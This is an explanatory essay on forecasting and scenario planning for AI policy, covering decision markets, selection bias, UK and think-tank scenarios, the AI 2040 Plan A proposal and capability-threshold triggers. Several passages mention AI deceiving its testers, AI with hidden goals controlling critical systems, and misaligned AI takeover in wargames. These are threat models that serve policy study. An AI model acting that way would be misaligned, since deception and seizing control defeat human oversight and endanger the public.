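Suppose that signs of danger, such as an AI deceiving its testers, appear in half of all possible futures. Governments slow AI down in 80% of the dangerous futures and 10% of the calm ones. In a dangerous future, the risk of catastrophe is 40% without a slowdown and 20% with one. In a calm future, it is 4% without and 2% with. Out of 1,000 futures, we would expect:

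| | Futures | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Danger signs, slowdown | 400 | 80 |
| Danger signs, no slowdown | 100 | 40 |
| Calm, slowdown | 50 | 1 |
| Calm, no slowdown | 450 | 18 |

Catastrophe follows 81 of the 450 slowdowns (18%) and 58 of the 550 futures without a slowdown (about 10.5%). Slowing down halves the risk in both dangerous and calm futures, but someone who had only these two conditional forecasts would think it nearly doubles the risk. If governments slowed down in all 1,000 futures, there would be 110 catastrophes (11%), compared with 220 (22%) if they never did.

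The conditional forecasts are misleading because 89% of the slowdowns happen in dangerous futures, compared with 18% of the decisions not to slow down. Write D for whether the future is dangerous or calm. Then:

P(O given A) = Σ P(O given A and D) × P(D given A)

P(O given do(A)) = Σ P(O given A and D) × P(D)

The two formulas differ only in their weights. P(D given A) reflects which futures lead governments to slow down, while P(D) counts every future equally.

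In this example, a forecaster can avoid the mistake by giving separate forecasts for dangerous and calm futures, because nothing other than the level of danger affects both the decision and the risk. Real governments might also respond to secret test results, lobbying or an election, and a forecaster can't separate futures by factors they don't know about.

The bias can also make a policy look better than it is. A government willing to slow AI down might also inspect laboratories and pay for safety research. Futures with a slowdown would then be safer partly because of those measures, so the forecasts would overstate the slowdown's own effect. Dynomight gives a similar example. If President Trump declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, people would raise their estimate of the chance of nuclear war partly because he would seem more likely to take other risks.

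### Decision markets

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed using conditional forecasts to make decisions. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a chance of about 40%. A decision market has a set of contracts for each option and refunds trades on the options not chosen. For example, Tesla's board could compare traders' forecasts of the company's share price if it fired Elon Musk with their forecasts if it kept him. In his 2002 talk *Conditional Markets*, Hanson suggested similar comparisons for moving troops and raising interest rates. He calls government by such markets futarchy.

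A prediction market on the slowdown in the example would mislead a government. Traders who couldn't see the danger signs would price a catastrophe contract at 18 cents with a slowdown and 10.5 cents without one, and a government that followed those prices would reject a policy that halves the risk. The traders would still be pricing the contract correctly, because anyone who considered only the slowdown's effects and sold it at 11 cents would lose an average of 7 cents every time a slowdown happened.

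Hanson listed this problem in the 2002 talk as "decision selection bias". He argues in *Decision Selection Bias* that it arises only when decision-makers use information that the prices don't reflect. His worst case is a board that knows exactly what the company would be worth with and without its chief executive, while traders know only a range. The traders' information suggests that the company would be worth more without the chief executive, but their conditional price is higher for keeping him or her. Hanson thinks such reversals are rare. To prevent them, he would let insiders trade, announce the time of the decision in advance, or let the market prices determine the decision. If officials who had seen the danger signs could trade in the slowdown market, they would push the prices towards 20 and 40 cents.

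Dynomight replies that putting the market in charge isn't enough. Suppose a market will flip whichever of two coins has the more expensive contract, and a contract pays $1 if its coin lands heads. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads and a 41% chance of being one that always lands tails. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but if traders may learn the truth about coin B before the market closes, they should pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the market will flip it and they will win. If B always lands tails, its price will fall, the market will flip A instead and they will get their money back.

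*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* describes how Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market on the prediction site Manifold. Under Bailey's rules, the truth about coin B was revealed a day before the market closed. Before then, traders bid coin B's price far above coin A's, as Dynomight had predicted.

However, Dynomight concedes that prices were accurate again by the time the market closed. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices are misleading when new information arrives after traders set them but before someone makes the decision. He advises avoiding that order of events.

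Dynomight's harder version makes the timing random. Every day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about coin B comes out. Half the time, the market closes first, and coin B is flipped without anyone knowing whether it always lands heads. The other half of the time, coin B is flipped only if it always lands heads. Coin B is therefore flipped in 79.5% of all cases and lands heads in 59% of all cases, so the contract is worth 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents. Hanson agrees that this price would be far too high. He would hold a new market just before each possible decision, with the options of coin A, coin B, or waiting.

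A parliament could do that before a vote on a fixed date. It would be harder to do for a slowdown that might follow an accident at any time.

*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias remains even when the market makes the decision and everyone is rational. For example, spending half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square would do slightly more harm than good, but traders might believe that the market would approve it only if the economy were strong. Contracts on national welfare would then be worth more with the bull than without it, so the market would approve it. The market might also reject a good stimulus package, because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming. A deliberate AI slowdown is more like the stimulus package, since approval would suggest that some traders had seen something frightening.

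This argument holds only if traders have information that the price doesn't yet reflect. The article accepts that the bias shrinks when everyone is well informed, but then a government has little need for a market. The article's real-world evidence is weak. In the mid-2000s, Ford's employees traded on whether customers would like new car features if Ford tested them, and they priced the unpromising ones too high. They may have reasoned that Ford would test a silly feature only if it knew something they didn't. But the researchers who studied the markets at first counted as losses some trades that Ford may have refunded.

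Hanson's other remedy is to randomly reject about 5% of the changes that the market would otherwise accept. In the slowdown example, this would raise the forecast without a slowdown only from 10.5% to about 11.5%, because few of the cases without a slowdown would be random rejections. A reader commenting on Hanson's post asked whether the contract should instead pay out only after a random decision. That would work much better here, because random rejections happen in the same mix of futures as slowdowns, with eight dangerous futures for every calm one. Traders would therefore forecast a 36% risk after a random rejection and 18% after a slowdown, and the government could see that slowing down halves the risk.

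### Why honest forecasts can require random choices

Experts may also have a reason to lie about the options. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues imagine a manager who will hire whichever of two developers seems more likely to finish a project on time. The current forecasts are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. An expert agrees with the forecast for B but believes the forecast for A should be 70%. The manager pays experts for improving a forecast, but can check only the forecast for the developer who is hired.

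If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing, because B's forecast was already right. If the expert pushes B's forecast below 70% by pretending that B is incompetent, the manager hires A and pays the expert for improving A's forecast, and nobody finds out that the expert lied about B.

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that no scoring rule can make honesty an expert's best strategy in such a market if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. Chen and colleagues extended the result, proving that a rule can make honesty strictly best only if every option has some chance of being chosen, however bad its forecast. If the manager will certainly not hire B, an expert's pay can't depend on whether a statement about B was true, so no rule can reward honesty about B.

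When every option does have a chance, the solution is to divide each payment by the probability of the option taken. If the manager hires A with a probability of only 5%, experts receive 20 times the usual payment for their forecasts about A. The small chance and the large payment cancel out:

0.05 × (1/0.05) × payment = payment

Experts can then expect to earn the same amount from an honest forecast whichever developer seems likely to get the job, so they gain nothing by steering the decision.

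The same weighting can remove selection bias. Suppose the governments in the slowdown example did decide by chance, with an 80% probability of slowing down in dangerous futures and 10% in calm ones. Dividing the number of catastrophes in each row of the table by the probability of the decision made in that row gives 80/0.8 + 1/0.1 = 110 with a slowdown and 40/0.2 + 18/0.9 = 220 without one, which are the correct figures of 11% and 22%. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* therefore seems to go too far in claiming that no payment rule can both reveal what a policy causes and let people act on it.

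But Chen and colleagues assume that experts don't care which option wins, and AI companies would care a great deal about a slowdown. The article on futarchy gives the example of a bad contractor who wants government work. Suppose only a random 1% of markets pay out, and officials follow the prices in 80% of the rest. The contractor could then risk almost 160 times the value of the contract on misleading trades and still expect to profit.

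Random choices may be tolerable for a company that hires a hundred developers a year, but they are much harder to justify when nobody can reverse the decision. In a dangerous future, the risk of catastrophe is 20% with a slowdown and 40% without. A government that kept a 5% chance of racing ahead anyway, in order to get honest advice, would add one percentage point to the risk. Cutting that chance to 0.1% would lower the added risk to 0.02 points, but the government would then have to multiply some payments by 1,000. Experts also couldn't collect any payment after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

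The government would also have to act on the result of the dice roll, and if that result was to race ahead, ministers would have a strong reason to roll again. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that forecasters don't need to know the exact decision rule as long as they trust that every option has a real chance of being chosen. Few people would trust a government to risk a disaster for the sake of a scoring rule. Chen and colleagues admit that, in their hiring example, even the manager's promise to risk hiring the slower developer is "simply not credible".

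*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests paying experts to forecast a proxy, something observable whichever option the decision-maker takes. For a government considering a slowdown, the proxy might be how often existing AIs deceive their testers. The government could then always choose the option that looked best. But the advice would be good only if the proxy was closely related to the risk of catastrophe, and the market couldn't establish that.

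### Can a government forecast its own choice?

A cabinet deciding whether to slow AI down might ask its own members how likely they are to do it. Some philosophers think this question makes no sense while the members are still deciding. Isaac Levi called the idea "deliberation crowds out prediction".

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that a model of a decision should contain no probabilities for the decision-maker's own options. Ministers comparing options need to know what each would lead to and how much they would like the result, but not how likely they are to choose it. Spohn also thought that bets couldn't measure such a probability. If you bet someone that they won't drink tea, they can win by drinking it. Whether they accept depends on whether the winnings are worth giving up coffee, not on how likely they thought they were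 to drink tea.

If ministers can't assign a probability to a slowdown, Spohn's argument implies that they can't assign an unconditional one to anything that depends on it. In the earlier example, the chance of transformative AI by 2028 was 60% without a slowdown, 10% with one and 45% overall. Anyone who knows these three numbers can work out the chance of a slowdown:

(0.60 − 0.45) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.30

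So on Spohn's view, a cabinet deciding whether to slow down can have the 60% and the 10% but not the 45%.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, also argued from bets. Suppose a minister wants to sign a treaty and can buy a bet that pays $100 if they sign. At any price below $100, the minister can profit by buying the bet and signing. If people's bets show what they believe, the minister must be certain of signing. But someone who is certain of signing has no choice left to make, and so has no use for a theory of rational choice. Levi called probabilities for one's own options a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, though he didn't think they were contradictory.

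The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz disagreed in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, pointing out that people might not want to bet on doing something if they doubted they would go through with it. Levi answered that an action people can't be sure of carrying out doesn't count as one of their options. This distinction is useful for governments, because a cabinet can choose to propose a law to parliament but can only forecast whether parliament will pass it.

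The philosopher James Joyce defended self-prediction in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002). He argued that Levi relied on a flawed account of how to measure belief, and that people couldn't be free agents without beliefs about what they were going to do. Alan Hájek also defends self-prediction in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He observes that people usually have better evidence about their own choices than onlookers do, so it would be odd if only the onlookers could forecast them. Suppose you read a file about an unnamed official, estimate a 70% chance that the official will sign a treaty, and then discover that the official is you. Hájek finds it strange that this discovery should leave you without an estimate.

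In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) think it is less strange than it sounds to say that people don't hold probabilities about a choice while they are making it. When a satnav is recalculating, its old route may still be in memory, but the driver shouldn't follow it. Similarly, someone who is still deciding might remember giving themselves a 70% chance of signing without currently believing it. Liu and Price think much of the dispute is about whether to call that remembered number a belief.

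A government can mostly avoid taking sides, because Joyce agrees with Levi and Spohn that beliefs about what you will choose don't help justify that choice. So a cabinet's forecast that it probably won't slow AI down is no reason to rule out a slowdown.

Spohn and Levi do allow people to forecast choices they aren't yet making. Spohn, for example, says he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, which he takes to mean that he is unlikely to face a situation where shorts would be best. A cabinet can likewise forecast whether its successors will keep a slowdown in place, and it should, because a treaty that the next government will abandon may not be worth much.

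Rabinowicz suggests that a person might keep forecasting and choosing in separate parts of the mind. A government can assign them to separate offices. Its forecasters could give the 45% to a ministry that plans school budgets and has no say over AI. They should give the cabinet forecasts of what would happen if it slowed down and if it didn't, with as much detail as possible about the circumstances. If ministers have already seen signs of danger, the figures they need from the catastrophe example are 20% and 40%. The 18% and 10.5% are forecasts for someone who, unlike the cabinet, doesn't know why the cabinet is acting.

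## How scenario planning handles several possible futures

A government can also plan without probabilities, using scenario planning. Its planners describe a handful of futures, work out how a policy would do in each, and look for a version of the policy that does tolerably well in all of them. The oil company Shell made this method famous in the early 1970s, when its planners described a sharp rise in oil prices shortly before one happened. The method is attractive for AI because forecasters disagree so much. But planners still have to decide how much money to spend preparing for each future, which is hard without some idea of how likely each one is.

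### From 32 futures to five

In June 2026 the British government's science advisers published five scenarios for its departments to use. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) bases them on six "critical uncertainties", very important questions that nobody can yet answer: how capable AI will become, how many companies and countries will control the best systems, whether AI will stay secure and under human control, how widely people will use it, how many jobs it will replace, and how far countries will cooperate.

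The Office scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 combinations. In 2023, when it had only five uncertainties, it kept the number manageable by considering just the two extremes of each, which gave 32 combinations. The planners then compared every extreme with every other and threw out the combinations that didn't make sense. A single implausible pair rules out eight of the 32, because the other three uncertainties can still go either way. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. For 2026 the Office made job losses a separate uncertainty, rewrote all the scenarios and added one with entirely new themes, Augmented Growth.

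The experts voted for a varied set of scenarios, so their selection does not mean that each has a 20% chance. The Office gives no likelihoods and expects the real future to mix elements of several scenarios.

The five scenarios assume only three levels of AI capability. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028 and AI beats people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of what a person working remotely can do. In Take-Off, AI beats experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029 and has hidden goals its makers never intended.

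AI is equally capable in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but unemployment is stable in the first and as high as in a recession in the second. In Augmented Growth, several American companies lead the field, and law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. In Transformation Economy, two companies dominate and most firms automate whatever they can. Even an exact forecast of how capable AI will be in 2030 would therefore be of little use for predicting how many people will have jobs.

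The Office leaves anything the British government might do out of its scenarios, so that departments can add a policy and see what changes. If a scenario already included a retraining scheme, departments couldn't use that scenario to find out whether the country needed one. Leaving out government policy works for Britain because British policy has little influence on how fast American and Chinese companies improve their AI. It would work much less well for the United States, where a federal decision could move the country from one scenario to another.

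### One policy in five futures

Suppose ministers want to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI, so that these workers can supervise and audit AI instead. The ministers plan to pay for the scheme out of income tax. In the table below, the middle column comes from the Office's scenarios, and the last column is a rough judgement of how well the scheme would work.

| Scenario | Jobs in 2030 | The retraining scheme |
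|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI replaces mainly junior staff, and few new jobs appear | Cheap, but some graduates find no AI systems to audit |
| Open Frontier | Technology, finance and professional firms make large layoffs; most people find new work, often at much lower pay | Too many applicants for the few good new jobs |
| Augmented Growth | Unemployment is stable, and many new jobs involve overseeing AI | Works as intended |
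| Transformation Economy | Only half of the people replaced find new work, and the new jobs are mainly manual or face to face | Trains people for the wrong jobs while tax revenue falls |
| Take-Off | Job losses are widespread, and AI beats experts at nearly all cognitive work | Trains people to supervise AI that they can't understand |

The scheme works as intended in only one of the five futures. Ministers could improve it by letting people train as carers or electricians, topping up the wages of those who take worse jobs, and letting the budget grow automatically with the number of claims. Paying for the scheme is harder, because in Transformation Economy income tax revenue falls and much of the profit from AI goes abroad. A tax on British companies' profits might therefore not fill the gap, but a tax on AI services sold in Britain might.

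Even the improved scheme doesn't address the main danger in Take-Off, which is that AI with hidden goals has significant control over critical systems. Ministers would need a separate policy for that. They can discover this in an afternoon without agreeing on how likely Take-Off is. But without that agreement, they can't decide in an afternoon how to divide a budget between retraining and protecting the power grid.

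### Scenarios from Brussels and from RAND

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, presents five scenarios with two endings each in *The future of AI*. It started from two main questions: whether AI that automates research will improve quickly or level off, and whether one dominant actor or many will develop it. Like the British planners, CFG consulted experts and systematically compared combinations of uncertainties.

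For example, the ending of its Plateau scenario depends on whether one training run succeeds. Developers run short of good training data, investors lose interest, and in 2027 the leading company gambles on one last enormous training run. If the run disappoints, AI becomes a cheap and useful tool. If it succeeds, the ending is worse, because a rival soon releases a similar AI that anyone can download, hackers remove its safeguards, and a wave of automated cybercrime follows.

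CFG's scenarios include government responses. After the cybercrime wave, for example, the United States, the EU and China hurriedly ban the open publication of large AI models. Including these responses makes the scenarios more realistic than the British ones, but a minister who wanted to test such a ban would first have to remove it from the scenario.

CFG also lists each scenario's assumptions, so it is easier to tell when one is out of date. Plateau's assumptions are that AI hits a hard ceiling, struggles with long tasks and loses its funding. The British Office reports that the largest technology companies more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025. It also reports that the length of software task an AI could complete about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A planner could reasonably spend little time on Plateau, at least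 with its original dates.

In RAND's 2026 study, Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to build scenarios and to stop arguing about precise probabilities, though they don't provide a finished set of scenarios. For example, rapid growth in computing power is a reason to have a plan for AGI arriving early, even if nobody can agree on how likely that is. They also advise asking conditional questions, which a planner can ask about each scenario. A venture capitalist and a security official, they note, could accept the same forecast and still choose differently because they care about different things.

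Language models wrote most of the first draft of the RAND study. Sarma and colleagues disclose that they used GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, and that human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The human reviewers may well have caught any errors. But using models made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is awkward for a study that recommends keeping forecasters independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. The study's figures, which readers can check elsewhere, probably deserve more weight than its choice of what to emphasise.

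### A future that its authors recommend

*AI 2040: Plan A* describes the future the AI Futures Project recommends, in which a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The two governments stop new training runs in 2029 while they set up inspections, then let AI improve slowly under four principles: take as much time as safety requires, publish almost all AI research, let many companies and countries catch up, and keep the progress reversible. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts.

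This would still be a very fast change by ordinary standards. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year in the scenario, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. The AI Futures Project hopes for this future, but the British retraining scheme would be nearly useless in it too.

Plan A also describes what could happen if the United States chose differently, and unlike the British scenarios, it gives probabilities. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) collects the figures. The ranges for each plan's likelihood cover five authors' answers. The last column gives Eli Lifland's estimates, assuming the United States tries the plan from early 2029.

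| Plan | What happens | Chance of happening | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China agree to a verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% |
| B | The US sabotages Chinese AI and uses its longer lead for safety work | 8–15% | 50% |
| C+ | The US slows its own companies by regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| C | The leading company spends some of its lead on safety | 10–20% | 40% |
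| D | Companies race at almost full speed | 25–50% | 25% |

They also describe Plan S, which stops the development of more powerful AI for years, but don't estimate its chances separately. The earlier figure of 5–20%, which 80,000 Hours also gives, covers both Plan A and similar plans.

The table gives a reason to work on a plan that will probably never happen. If campaigners could make Plan A 10 percentage points more likely and Plan D 10 points less likely, the chance of avoiding a takeover would rise by 0.1 × (72 − 25), or 4.7 points. Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. Even under Plan A, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%.

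Many readers found it hard to tell which events the authors wanted and which they expected. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that everything except the main recommendations is a prediction of what would follow, and admitted that the team could have made this clearer. In the scenario, for example, the American government shares its AI wealth with its citizens and gives foreigners much less. The authors would prefer that foreigners get more, but they didn't think Americans would agree.

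### The politics that Plan A assumes

The scenario follows an unusual rule. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as it naturally would, which includes trying to thwart the United States when that is to its advantage. This lets a reader see how a good policy would do against realistic opponents, but it leaves out the most doubtful part, whether the United States would choose the policy.

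Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change on which the policy depends. Plan A would attract China because it lets Chinese companies see American research and catch up, but those are the concessions Washington is least likely to make. An American president also can't reorganise an industry by decree, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property and the Senate must approve formal treaties. China's government could direct its companies more easily but would find it much harder to open military-linked research to foreign inspectors.

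Friedman also argues that inspections can show that a country has broken an agreement, but don't give it a reason to keep one after its leaders or its relative power have changed. The authors largely accept that such changes could lead a country to stop complying, and Friedman cites their estimate of a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If Plan A has a 3–15% chance of starting and a 52% chance of lasting that long, the chance that it does both is about 2–8%.

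To discourage cheating, the proposed deal would have China build new data centres in Canada, and the United States build its own in Mongolia, so that each could destroy the other's if the deal broke down. A critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that a country might use this power for other purposes. China might gain by provoking the destruction of everyone's AI chips if its economy depended on them less than America's did. The post also criticises the deal for having no procedure for reaching decisions. Kokotajlo expects governments to watch each other's research and then argue, bargain and threaten case by case, at least at first. They probably would, but agreements also collapse through disputes of this kind.

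Other critics think the AI Futures Project overlooked possible futures. A reader commenting on its announcement asked why an American government frightened of the AI companies wouldn't take them over. The United States has nationalised companies before and once banned alcohol, so a takeover is at least as plausible as data centres in Mongolia.

Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* defends the authors by arguing that political ideas often look hopelessly naive until the reasons for them become compelling. That does happen, but the argument doesn't help anyone estimate when it will. Kokotajlo himself considers any major deal with China unlikely. He now wishes the scenario had begun with the United States regulating its own companies and then inviting China to match it, because the offer would be more convincing and the safety benefits would start sooner. Friedman also prefers smaller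 steps, such as crisis hotlines and limited inspections of civilian data centres.

The team has tested parts of the plan in role-playing exercises. It has run about 100 games in which people play presidents, companies and AIs, and about ten of them began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average than the rest. But in about two of them, governments restricted computing power so tightly that researchers learned little about alignment. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over. The exercises are good evidence that a slowdown can be wasted. Because the organisers assumed an agreement from the start, the results don't show whether the two countries would make one.

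### The climate scientists' argument about probabilities

Climate scientists have already argued about whether scenarios should come with probabilities. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and declined to say any was more likely than another. Its next major report, in 2001, used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100. Many countries could manage the low end, but the high end would be disastrous, so governments wanted to know which was more likely.

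That year, the climatologist Stephen Schneider complained in *Nature* that policymakers can't judge how serious a danger is without knowing its probability. If the experts wouldn't supply probabilities, Schneider argued, people who knew less would make up their own. Treating the scenarios as equally likely wouldn't solve the problem, because the estimated chance of dangerous warming would then depend on which scenarios the IPCC happened to include.

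Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped create the scenarios, replied that emissions differ from the physical climate. Scientists can use measurements to estimate how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, but emissions in 2100 depend on what people decide, and nobody can observe the century many times to count how often people burn coal. They feared that assigning probabilities would present a few experts' opinions as a scientific finding.

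Schneider's prediction came true within months, when Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a 90% range of 1.7 to 4.9°C of warming for a world without climate policy. Their calculation was careful, but it treated the emissions scenarios as equally likely, an assumption the scenarios' creators had refused to make.

People misunderstood the next generation of scenarios more seriously. Many scientists and journalists called RCP8.5, the scenario with the highest emissions, "business as usual", although it was near the top of the range that researchers had published for a world without climate policy. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Nature* that it would require burning about five times as much coal by 2100, possibly more than could be mined. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming, while RCP8.5 implied nearly 5°C. Other researchers replied that total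 emissions since 2005 had closely matched RCP8.5, but the dispute was mainly about the end of the century.

This is a strong argument for giving at least rough probabilities. Readers choose a base case even if a report doesn't name one, and they often choose the most dramatic. Experts also tend to reveal their views anyway. The British Office gives no likelihoods for its scenarios, but one of its main findings is that a few companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI. That makes Open Frontier, in which many companies and countries compete at the top, look less likely than the other four. CFG says it isn't predicting a single outcome, but it also says that AI is unlikely to cause little disruption. Readers would learn more from an explicit estimate, such as "we give Open Frontier a 5–15% chance", than from having to infer one.

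Grübler and Nakicenovic were right about readers who can influence emissions. A government deciding whether to cut emissions needs to know what each choice would lead to, as does the cabinet deciding whether to slow AI down. A farmer deciding whether to dig a reservoir can't influence world emissions, so he needs to know how likely each scenario is. The same set of scenarios can serve both readers if it includes separate estimates of what happens under each policy and how likely each policy is, as Plan A does.

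### Vivid futures seem more likely

Writing a detailed scenario can distort the probability that people give it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1982 with 115 professionals at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14%. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations that year, and their average was 0.47%. The longer story can't be more likely, because every future in which it happens also counts towards the shorter one. But the invasion gave people a reason to believe in the break.

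The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested what happens when experts work through several futures, as they would in a scenario workshop. In experiments described in his 2005 book on political judgement, specialists estimated the chances of different outcomes for Canada, including its break-up. Tetlock then had them imagine in detail how each outcome might come about and asked for new estimates. Their estimates for the imagined outcomes rose, and the probabilities they gave to outcomes that couldn't happen together added up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were more susceptible to this effect than stubborn ones because they could imagine so many outcomes and then found them hard to dismiss.

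Suppose officials at a workshop on AI begin by giving slow progress a 60% chance, steady progress 30% and a take-off 10%. They spend a morning on each of the last two and raise them to 45% and 25%, but leave slow progress alone. The total is now 130%. If they use the 25% to set a budget, they will spend too much on a take-off. Dividing all three by 1.3 brings the total back to 100% and the take-off down to 19%, which is still nearly double their original estimate. They might have learned something that justifies the increase, or they might just have enjoyed the story. A sensible precaution is to write down estimates before the workshop and require a reason for each change.

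Later experiments suggest that scenarios also do some good. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported that management students who went through a scenario exercise were less swayed by the wording of a choice. In 2015 Shardul Phadnis and colleagues found that considering several scenarios made transport specialists favour more flexible investments, though it didn't reliably make them less confident. Neither study followed real decisions long enough to learn whether they turned out better. The Government Office for Science says that departments across the British government have used its earlier AI scenarios, but it doesn't report whether any policy improved as a result.

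### Options that work in many futures

Planners call an option robust if it does acceptably well in a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. The city that had to prepare for transformative AI gives a simple example. Preparing cost 10 and reduced the loss from 100 to 20:

| | AI arrives by 2028 | AI doesn't arrive by 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |
| Prepare | 30 | 10 |

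A city with no idea of the probabilities can compare how much it might regret each choice. If it does nothing and AI arrives, it loses 70 more than it had to. If it prepares and AI doesn't arrive, it loses 10 more than it had to. It prepares, because that choice has the smaller worst-case regret.

The rule gives the same answer however unlikely the AI is. If the AI had a 1% chance of arriving by 2028, preparing would cost 10.2 on average and doing nothing would cost 1. The city would then waste money only because someone had put a far-fetched future in the table. Planners who refuse to give probabilities still judge them when they decide which scenarios to include.

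Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND developed a better method, robust decision making, which considers probabilities last. They use a computer to test a plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures and look for what the failures have in common. Decision-makers then ask only whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about. The city would learn that doing nothing is a mistake if the chance of arrival exceeds 12.5%. Officials who could never agree whether the chance was 30% or 60% might easily agree that it was above 12.5%.

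Some robust options for AI are cheap, such as employing government staff who can test advanced AI. They will be useful in Slow Burn and indispensable in Take-Off. Sarma and colleagues recommend continuing to invest in innovation regardless of beliefs about timelines. They also value flexibility, because a fixed investment that looks sensible today may be useless if AI improves faster than expected. Stopping all AI development is not robust, because it would be very expensive in any future where AI was easy to control.

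### Signposts and triggers

A planner who can't find an option that works in every future can change course as the evidence comes in. A signpost is an observable event or measurement, named in advance, that shows which future is becoming more likely. A trigger is a signpost tied in advance to a particular action. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should abandon the assumptions behind slow scenarios if AI can independently complete software projects that last several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research. These are good signposts, but they would need to specify what the government will do in response to become triggers.

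A trigger has to come early enough to leave time for the action. England's Environment Agency plans to decide by 2040 how to replace or upgrade the barrier that protects London from floods, although the new defences may not be needed until about 2070. AI allows much less time. The rise from 4 minutes to 12 hours that the Government Office for Science reports is a 180-fold increase in 23 months, so the length of task doubled about every three months. If this continues, the right level for a trigger is:

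trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(time needed to act ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a government wants inspectors in place before AI can do a two-week project (80 working hours), and needs a year to hire and train them. At four doublings of task length a year, it should start hiring when AI can do tasks of 80/16 = 5 hours. AI had passed that level by February 2026. If the government waited until AI could do the two-week project, its inspectors would be a year late. For the same reason, Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI came in the late 2020s.

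They don't recommend acting this early on everything. A labour ministry can wait for layoffs before expanding most of its programmes, because it can still help people after they lose their jobs. But a ministry responsible for preventing engineered pandemics has to act before the first one occurs.

Signposts can also stop working. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in July that METR, whose tests produced the figures for task length, had largely stopped publishing scores because the best AIs had become too good for its tasks. A government waiting for an official score of 80 hours might never get one. Automation of AI research may be a better signpost, but only the AI companies can measure it well. Sarma and colleagues note that companies may not want to share the numbers if rivals or regulators could use them. Planners therefore need more than one signpost and a rule for what to do if a measurement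 stops.

### The AI companies' own triggers

Leading AI companies already have triggers of this kind, which they call capability thresholds. A company names a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon, and says what safeguards it will add once its AI has that ability. The Government Office for Science notes that AI crossed critical thresholds in 2025. In May of that year, Anthropic added stronger security and stricter filters to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help with such weapons. Adding safeguards before being sure is sensible when a test may miss what an AI can do.

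OpenAI's framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels. If a model reaches the "High" level, the company must have safeguards in place before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards during development, because a model that powerful could be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. But OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

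Anthropic has faced the same difficulty. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, although it still says it will adjust its pace to safety conditions. A company that stops alone loses customers and researchers, so its promise to stop is least reliable when stopping would hurt the company most.

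The companies also choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide whether a model has passed. A government could take over some of this work and apply the same thresholds to every company in the country, so that none would lose ground to a domestic rival by complying. They could still lose ground to foreign rivals, so Plan A proposes a ceiling on capabilities that the United States and China raise at the same time and by the same amount.

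## How conditional forecasts are tracked and scored

Planners who tie actions to forecasts need to know which forecasters to trust. They can find out by scoring past forecasts, usually with a formula that the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for forecasts of the weather:

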